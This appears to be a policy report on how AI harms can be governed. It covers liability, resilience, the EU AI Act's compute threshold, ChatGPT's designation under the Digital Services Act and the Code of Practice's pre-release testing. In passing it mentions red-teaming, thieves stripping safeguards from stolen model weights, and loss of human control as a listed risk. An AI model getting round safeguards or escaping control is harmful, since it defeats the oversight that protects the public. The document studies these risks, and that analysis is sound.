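Legislators who regulate in advance have to predict which products will do harm. Liability law lets them leave that prediction to firms, which usually know their products better than officials do. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't listed. Liability law also requires no paperwork from firms whose products harm nobody.

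How well liability deters harm depends on how often victims win compensation. If a harm has probability *p* and size *H*, and victims are compensated in a share *q* of cases, the firm expects to pay *q* × *p* × *H*. That gives it enough reason to prevent the harm only if *q* is close to one. With AI, *q* may be far lower, because victims may not know that AI was involved or may be unable to prove what it did.

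In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have raised *q*. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had shown that a company breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's output, but the claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left claims based on fault to the national laws of the 27 member states.

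The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, so claimants may be able to bring some claims against the model's provider.

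The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. People cannot claim under it for discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss alone. These are some of the most likely harms from a recruitment assistant or a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, so victims must rely on other laws.

Liability also works badly when harm is diffuse. If false but plausible text makes millions of people slightly less willing to trust evidence, no one has lost enough to hire a lawyer. When harm is irreversible, compensation comes too late for the victims, and the threat of having to pay it may be too weak a deterrent. A company worth €5 billion can lose at most €5 billion, so it has no more financial reason to avoid an accident that would do €100 billion of damage than one that would do €5 billion. Compulsory insurance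 would increase the money available for compensation, but insurers would have to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

Advance regulation can make liability more effective. A court has to decide how careful a company should have been and what it knew, and the tests and records that the AI Act requires can supply evidence on both points.

### Building resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines resilience as a society's capacity to withstand harmful shocks, recover from them and adapt afterwards. Supporters of resilience expect dangerous capabilities to spread however the law regulates models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because the enriched uranium needed to make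 them is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since its basic techniques are public and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

On this view, keeping a capability from the public gains a few months at most. Gaining more time would require governments to license releases and restrict open-weight models, which would burden companies and ordinary users to stop a few criminals. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner likewise thinks that a strict regime would fail and damage freedom.

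Kapoor and Narayanan take cybersecurity as their main precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and learned to distribute fixes faster. Attackers had free access to automated tools that found flaws far faster than people could, but defenders knew their own systems better and often made better use of the tools. The transition was still painful, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. Because a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whether or not AI helped the attacker.

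In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend the argument from misuse to society's adjustment to AI in general. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. Established institutions provide stability during that change, but they need serious reform. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, regulators will need to ask whether trials can safely become faster too. The paper calls for many kinds of defence, including work on making models behave as intended, and describes resilience as the most neglected.

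Supporters of resilience seem more confident than the evidence justifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts uneven and largely untested, and some tools, such as detectors of AI-generated content, are at an early stage. Success in cybersecurity may not carry over to other fields. *Small models, big threats* warns that defensive AI may do poorly against threats where attackers have the advantage. Even for ordinary uses, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

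Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience is politically difficult because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which they think the US government handles badly. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice but does little to protect a hospital in the meantime. They also accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, so their position is compatible with a limited rule on models.

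### The recruitment assistant

Each approach would deal with a different part of the harm to applicants with career breaks.

| Approach | Harm it can reach | When | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses | Unfair scores in this product, including those nobody complains about | Before sale and during use | Software firm and employer |
| Rules on models | A tendency that many products share | Before the model's release and at updates | Model provider |
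| Liability | Losses of applicants who can establish unlawful discrimination | Months or years after rejection | Usually the employer |
| Resilience | Long-term exclusion from work | Before and after rejection | Employers and taxpayers |

Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects 200 women, who lose an average of €5,000 each, and the software firm could have prevented this €1 million of harm with €100,000 of testing. The testing would be worthwhile, but if only one victim in 50 wins compensation, the total payout is €20,000, and a firm that cares only about money will not test. A rule that requires testing before sale does not depend on any of the women finding out what happened.

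A rejected applicant may find out very little. EU equality law makes the employer disprove discrimination once the applicant has established facts that suggest it, but applicants have no general right to those facts. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a job as a software developer, was not entitled to know whether it had hired somebody else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count in her favour. An applicant rejected over a career gap spent travelling would be worse off still, because equality law does not prohibit rejection on that ground.

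A duty on the model's provider could reduce the bias in every product at once, but the AI Act imposes such a duty only if the model poses systemic risk and the bias counts as a systemic risk. Resilience measures, such as keeping other routes into work open or running public audits that compare employers' software, would help people whom several employers reject, but the first 200 women would still lose their interviews. Regulating uses does the most good here because the product and employer are identifiable, the harm is measurable before sale, and documentation from the model's provider would make the measurement cheaper.

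### A private attacker

The result is different if a man at home uses a language model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because doctors cannot see her records. He is not a deployer under the AI Act because he is acting privately. Criminal law already forbids what he does, so another rule on uses would add little.

Rules on models could prevent this attack, with the provider bearing the cost. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act's most demanding duties against misuse fall on providers of models with systemic risk, while firms closer to the user have mostly general duties, such as ensuring robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also protect these models from theft, because a thief with the parameters can remove the safeguards. But neither the misuse duties nor the theft duty applies if the attacker downloads a less advanced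 open-weight model.

Suing the attacker would probably recover nothing. The hospital could not sue the model's provider under the Product Liability Directive, which allows only individuals to claim. The patient's family might be able to, and the attacker's guilt would not reduce the provider's liability if a defect in the model had contributed to the death. The family would first have to find out which model he used, then persuade a court that it was defective even though it worked as he instructed.

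Tested backups and quick repairs could keep a hospital's records available whichever model an attacker used, or if he used none. The hospital or the taxpayer would have to pay for them before the attack. For this kind of harm, resilience offers the broadest protection, and restrictions on the best models can give hospitals time to build it. If the attacker were trying to start an epidemic instead, defence would be slower and failure harder to reverse, so there would be a stronger case for restricting models even if that gained only a few months.

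### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are factual. Ebers doubts that a provider can deal with risks it cannot foresee, while Gebru and colleagues doubt that downstream firms can deal with faults they cannot inspect. Researchers could test both claims by giving several software firms the same biased model, some with the provider's test results and some without, and measuring the bias in the finished products. They could also measure how long open-weight models take to match a dangerous capability, how many victims of faulty AI learn of it, and how quickly hospitals recover from simulated attacks. The answers, which may differ by type of harm, would change how much each remedy is worth.

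Even if they had all the answers, people would disagree about who should pay. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but anyone who thinks companies should pay for the dangers they create will see this as a drawback. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that resilience must be fair, taking into account who bears the harms as well as who benefits. A poor hospital, for example, may be unable to afford the defences that a wealthy one can buy.

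People also differ over how much evidence should justify a restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification when companies are restricted because of harms that have not yet happened. Two people could agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to allow its release. Ebers's proposal to weigh risks against benefits leads to a similar disagreement. He would have regulators take into account that the recruitment assistant fills vacancies a week sooner, but people who think the law should start from rights would deny that faster hiring can make up for discrimination.

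## Which models should carry the heaviest duties?

The heaviest duties are expensive, so they should apply to the models that could do the most harm, and providers need to know whether their models are covered early enough to plan. Legislators have four main ways to define which models are covered.

| Line drawn by | What it measures | When it can be known | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Roughly, before training starts | Misses efficient and specialised models, and catches outdated ones |
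| Measured capability | What the model can do in tests | By forecast before training, by testing afterwards | Misses abilities that nobody tested for |
| Number of users | How many people or firms use a product | After release | Misses dangerous models with few users |
| Developer's size or spending | The resources of the company | From budgets and annual accounts | Misses small developers, and catches harmless models from large ones |

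Classification under the AI Act starts with compute, but only as evidence of capability. The European Commission can also consider the number of users. The developer's size does not affect the classification.

### The compute threshold

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a computer performs on decimal numbers.

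The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an approximation that works for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six.

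Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size.

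Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach the threshold in about 23 days if they ran at half that speed. On an earlier question-and-answer page, the European Commission put the cost of training at this scale at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

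The great advantage of compute is that providers have to plan it, so they can estimate it before there is a model to test or users to count. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it, which can mean before training begins. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 could have a model that used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

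The compute total has to include fine-tuning and the generation of any private synthetic data, even data the provider later discarded. The provider can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 operations, and brings the smaller model's total to about 7.1 × 10^24. The smaller model stays below the threshold, although it was trained partly on the output of a model well above it. Counting the parent's training would cause the opposite mistake, because even a weak model distilled from a large one would then cross the threshold.

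### Rebuttal and designation

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model will fall well short of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

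The European Commission does not accept the argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards. This rules out the exemption for near-perfect safeguards that Hacker and colleagues' reading of the Act might have allowed. The Commission's position seems right, because safeguards work only while the provider maintains them. A provider exempted from the rules because it had installed a filter would have no duty under them to keep the filter working.

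The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for this. Those in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute, which the Commission may infer from the cost, time or energy that training required. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds four more:

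- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- results on benchmarks, along with the model's autonomy, adaptability and access to tools;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to have a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access; and
- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no figure.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so having more than 10,000 business users does not by itself qualify a model for the heaviest duties. In its guidance on agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore qualify if it can operate a computer for hours without help. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

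The legal scholar Carey (2025) objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act does not specify how to weigh the criteria against one another. Carey also finds the definition of high-impact capabilities circular, since it compares each model with the most advanced models at the time. The European Commission accepts that the standard will change. A model that qualifies today may no longer be among the most advanced in two years, and its provider cannot calculate when that will happen.

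The moving standard is defensible if society adapts. Once hospitals have protected themselves against the attacks that a model makes possible, the model is less dangerous than it was at release. But if they have done nothing, an attacker can do as much damage with last year's model as before, even though a better one now exists. The Commission's earlier question-and-answer page said that the set of covered models may change because of both technical progress and adaptation by society, but the legal definition refers only to the most advanced models.

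### An ageing threshold

The Commission has not changed the threshold. Its online text of Article 51, which reflects the Act as in force on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, although the EU revised other parts of the Act in 2026. The Commission also does not appear to have replaced its July 2025 guidelines. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so by delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

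Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, and that observers expected tens more models to exceed it within months. Carey had put the number of models above the threshold at about 25 in 2025.

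More models cross the threshold as computing becomes cheaper. But better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A developer who needed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year would need only 4.75 × 10^24 three years later, less than half the threshold. The law would still cover the old model but not its equally capable successor, unless the Commission designated it.

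No single threshold can address both of these trends. A higher one would release providers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would miss even more of the efficient models. A lower one would cover some of those, but also many ordinary models whose providers would then have to rebut the presumption one by one. A higher threshold would be easier to justify if the Commission also tested and designated models below it, which requires staff and expertise as well as legal powers.

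Another criticism concerns computation after the initial training. The guidelines partly address this by treating everything the same provider does to a model after the first large training run as further development of that model. If a provider takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 3 × 10^24 teaching it to solve problems step by step, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts the model over the threshold. Providers therefore have to track the total.

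Training compute does not include the computation a model uses when it answers a question. A model can often answer a hard question better by working on it for longer, or by producing a hundred answers and selecting the best. An attacker who pays for more computation may therefore get more dangerous help from the same model. Carey notes that developers might put more of their computation into this stage, which would make training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

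The way companies build products causes a similar difficulty. CERRE (2025) observes that models increasingly build on one another's outputs and that many companies combine several models in one product. A product might send each question to the most suitable of four specialised models. If each model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, none would reach the threshold, although their combined training compute would be twice the threshold.

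Lastly, Carey points out that a model below the threshold could pose a systemic risk if it became part of critical infrastructure, while a model above it might pose none. This is a good objection to using compute as a general measure of risk, but a weaker one to using it to decide whose models to examine first, which is closer to what a rebuttable presumption does. A test for that purpose has to be easy to apply at an early stage, and some of its mistakes can be corrected later. Providers have a strong reason to report that the Act wrongly covers their models, but little reason to report that it wrongly leaves them out.

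### A biology model outside the definition

Changing the 10^25 threshold would not bring ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, under the heaviest duties. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model predicts what is missing. Researchers can use this to look for new medicines. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3 could also help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the heaviest duties should apply to it.

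Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and rest on the model's documentation. No experiment tested them. Obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection remain serious obstacles, and other researchers cited in the paper think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the danger. Although the evidence does not establish that ESM3 is dangerous, it is a reason to assess the model, as the heaviest duties would require.

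Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act, and ESM3 may not qualify as one. The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also exclude, for example, models of weather and physical systems that can do only a narrow set of tasks. ESM3 can do many different tasks, but all of them are in biology, and the Act does not specify whether that is general enough. The annex on designation explicitly mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can apply it only to a model that already qualifies as general-purpose.

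Judging by the compute figures, the gap is wider than the paper suggests. ESM3 comes in three sizes: 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while the larger two are available only through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest model, but that figure fits the largest far better. The standard formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens. Even ten passes through the data would leave the small model below 10^23 FLOP.

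This matters for the remedies. Qureshi and colleagues propose four:

- the Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act;
- it could revise its guidelines to drop the language requirement or recognise generality within one field;
- legislators could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose; or
- the EU could use other laws, such as export controls or its planned rules on biotechnology.

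They prefer designation together with new guidelines, since the Commission could do both on its own. But if the Commission only deleted the language requirement, the revised test would cover the largest ESM3 model and miss the one that anyone can download. The guidelines do allow exceptions for unusually general models below 10^23, so the Commission could still include the smaller model. Amending the Act would take longer, but it would let regulators ask directly whether a specialised model has a dangerous ability, without first deciding whether protein design is general.

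### Counting users

ESM3 could be dangerous with only a handful of users, whereas a chatbot's effects on elections or mental health depend heavily on how many people use it. The Digital Services Act sets its threshold for additional duties at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine" under that law. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

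*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the Digital Services Act's threshold for its heaviest duties. The Act predates ChatGPT and does not mention chatbots, but it defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT came to fit that definition when OpenAI gave it access to the web.

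OpenAI must now assess and reduce systemic risks in four categories:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security; and
- negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence.

None of these duties depends on how advanced the underlying model is. If OpenAI replaced the model with one trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the AI Act's presumption would not apply to the new model, but the company's duties under the Digital Services Act would stay the same. The company must also undergo independent audits, publish a register of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine want researchers to use that access to study how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, and whether it takes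 readers away from news publishers.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Suppose a teenager asks where to find a crisis line, and ChatGPT searches the web. That exchange clearly involves the search engine. If she then talks about her despair for an hour and the model replies without searching, the conversation may fall outside the designated service, although the danger to her is probably greater. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging.

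The conversation should arguably be included anyway, because the Digital Services Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function may be one of these. It shares a screen and a model with the search function, and a user may not notice when ChatGPT moves from one to the other. If the chat function isn't covered, OpenAI would still have to assess how the model selects, ranks and presents what it finds on the web. That would help with false election news but do little for the teenager.

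User counts can also miss broad reach. If a hundred companies each build a chatbot on the same model and each has two million users, the model reaches up to 200 million people, though no chatbot comes near 45 million. The people affected are not always users. A recruitment product with 500 employers as customers might score ten million applicants who never open it. For products like that, regulators would do better to count the people the system helps make decisions about.

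### Separating the risk from the models covered

The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the same definition determines both which harms count as systemic and which providers must address them. Hacker and colleagues propose that legislators first decide what makes a harm systemic, and then decide separately which models the duties should cover.

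Regulators could set a different threshold for each kind of harm. Compute and capability tests are suitable measures for malicious software, because the danger comes from what the model can do for a single attacker. The number of users is a suitable measure for emotional dependence, and the number of people affected is suitable for hiring. A protein model could fall under a rule for biological capabilities regardless of its size or number of users. The disadvantage is that providers would have to check each model against several thresholds, some of which the model might cross only after release. That seems reasonable for large providers, who already measure most of these things. The Commission would have to keep the tests simple for small providers.

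### Regulating companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would instead apply the heaviest duties to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes identifying these companies by a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole rather than only approving its loans one by one.

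Company-wide rules suit risks that are not specific to one model. A developer may use an unreleased model for its own research, or fail to protect its training methods from theft. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so the Act may not cover some of this activity. A rule for companies would also be harder to avoid. If a developer trained ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, none would cross the AI Act's threshold, but the company's spending would appear in its accounts. Company-wide rules would also spare a start-up that trained one unusually large model from having to set up a compliance department.

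Exempting start-ups is also the main weakness of this approach. A small company can distil a capable model cheaply or build a specialised one, as the start-up that developed ESM3 did. A large company might divide its work among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count the whole group's spending. Legislators can combine the criteria, as California did in SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers that meet both a training compute and a revenue criterion. This spares small companies but doesn't cover any dangerous model that the compute threshold alone would miss.

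## How can harms be assessed before release?

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but it gives little detail on how to do so. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared, describes a method. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, and providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

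### The Code's procedure

A provider that follows the chapter completes its full procedure at least once before releasing a model. Suppose a new model is good at writing software, and the provider wants to know whether criminals could use it to attack hospitals.

The provider first identifies risks. The European Commission's Code requires it to include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and humans losing control of the model. The provider must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The Code gives discrimination and public mental health as examples, so a provider could include biased recruitment scores or harm to suicidal users, but only if it concludes that these risks are systemic.

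For each risk, the provider writes scenarios. One might be the earlier case of the man who shuts down a hospital's computers from home. Under the Code, the provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

Then the provider evaluates the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario, or a low score might only reflect the testers' lack of skill. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

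The provider also models the steps by which the model could lead to harm, because a test result alone does not establish the risk. For example, an attacker targeting a hospital has to find a weakness in its network, write software that exploits it, avoid detection and stop the staff from restoring their backups. The model may help with writing the software but be useless for stopping the staff from restoring the backups.

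Next, the provider estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. It might estimate that the model raises a hospital's yearly chance of such an attack from 2% to 3% and that an attack costs €20 million, which makes the added expected harm €200,000 per hospital per year. The Code also accepts estimates in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. Outsiders could later compare numerical estimates with what happened, but could hardly do so with verbal ones.

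To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the provider compares the model with tiers it has defined in advance. Each tier describes a measurable level of capability, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The provider must leave a safety margin because the tests may have underestimated the model, the model may improve later, or somebody may get round the safeguards. For example, if a tier starts at completing half of a set of hacking tasks, a cautious provider might treat a model that completes 40% as having reached it. The Code does not specify the size of the margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

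Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It is due by the day of release, although the Office can allow another 15 working days if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The Office therefore doesn't approve models in advance, and it may receive the full reasoning after people have started using the model. The public sees less than the Office does, because providers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET regrets this because it limits public scrutiny.

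### What each kind of test can show

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three layers: what a model can do by itself, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once it is widely used. Most tests at the time covered only the first layer.

Benchmarks put the same questions to every model, so they are cheap, repeatable and good for comparing models. But the score also depends on how the tester asks. One study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of medical emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined that kind of test and found that the required answer format alone could move a model between 0% and 100% correct on a single case. Some of the failures occurred because the model had to reply with a letter from A to D, which patients don't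 ask chatbots to do. More natural conversations improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

In adversarial testing by experts, often called red-teaming, a specialist may spend days on one model, changing approach whenever it refuses. Finding one failure proves that it is possible, even if no benchmark contains the question that triggers it. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter the failure, because the specialist was looking for it. Finding no failures is only weak evidence that the model is safe, since a criminal may find one by searching for longer.

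Trials with human users can give very different results from tests of the model alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

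When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people using the models had. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

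Cheaper tests would have missed most of the problems found in the trial with people. On some topics, the models answered over 80% of medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than real people. The three models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A provider would still need a trial with people to support that claim, because neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted the original failure.

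The third layer, effects on society, is the hardest to study before release because these effects require widespread use. Providers can learn a little about them by testing a product with a limited group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the assistants' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and users felt better prepared. The survey took place immediately after the conversation, so it could not show whether the appointments went better. A trial of this size also could not show how clinics would cope if half their patients brought a list of questions from an AI.

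### Harm beyond existing tools

Some of the harm that people do with a model would have happened without it. Marginal risk is the part that the model adds:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it.

A model adds little risk if it repeats instructions that an attacker could find in a library. It can also reduce risk, for example when a chatbot gives safer advice than the websites people would otherwise have read.

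*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

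That is four people against five, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The models probably helped somewhat, but they often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

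Computer-based tests gave more alarming results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A provider that relied on either result would have expected far more practical help from AI than the laboratory trial found.

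The laboratory result soon became outdated. The trial ended in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and today's models are much more capable than those tested. The trial also took eight weeks, twice the 20 working days that the Code suggests as a minimum for an evaluation. Providers could run such trials on one model and use faster tests to judge how much its successor's capabilities have changed, but only if they know how results on the faster tests relate to success in the laboratory.

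Marginal risk also depends on what counts as an existing tool. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone. A provider today could compare its model with competitors' models and report a much smaller difference. Suppose each of ten successive releases increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10%. Each provider can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after the tenth release the number is 2.6 times what it was at the start. The Code has a shortcut for models that are about as safe as an earlier one, but the earlier model must have gone through the full procedure or have been on the market before the Code. This stops a provider from repeatedly comparing each model with the last one that took the shortcut. But nothing similar prevents the total from growing across fully assessed models. Providers should report the comparison with no AI as well as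 the comparison with existing AI.

### From error rates to expected harm

The same reasoning applies to accidents. In this illustrative example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 5% of them ask it one question each about medicines. Between 0.2% and 2% of the answers are dangerously wrong. Between 1% and 10% of the people who receive such an answer act on it and come to harm. The lowest estimate is

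100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 100 harmful events,

and the highest is

100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 10,000.

The result is uncertain by a factor of 100 because two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten. Measuring either input exactly would reduce the range to a factor of ten, so the two measurements are equally valuable in principle, but in practice their sample sizes differ. Suppose doctors check 10,000 answers and find that 0.6% are dangerous, with a 95% range of about 0.45% to 0.75%. Suppose researchers also observe 1,000 people who receive a dangerous answer in an imaginary scenario and find that 3% would act on it, with a 95% range of about 1.9% to 4.1%.

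| What the provider measures | Harmful events | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 to 10,000 | 100 |
| How many people act on a dangerous answer | 190 to 4,100 | 22 |
| How many answers are dangerous | 225 to 3,750 | 17 |
| Both | about 430 to 1,540 | 3.6 |

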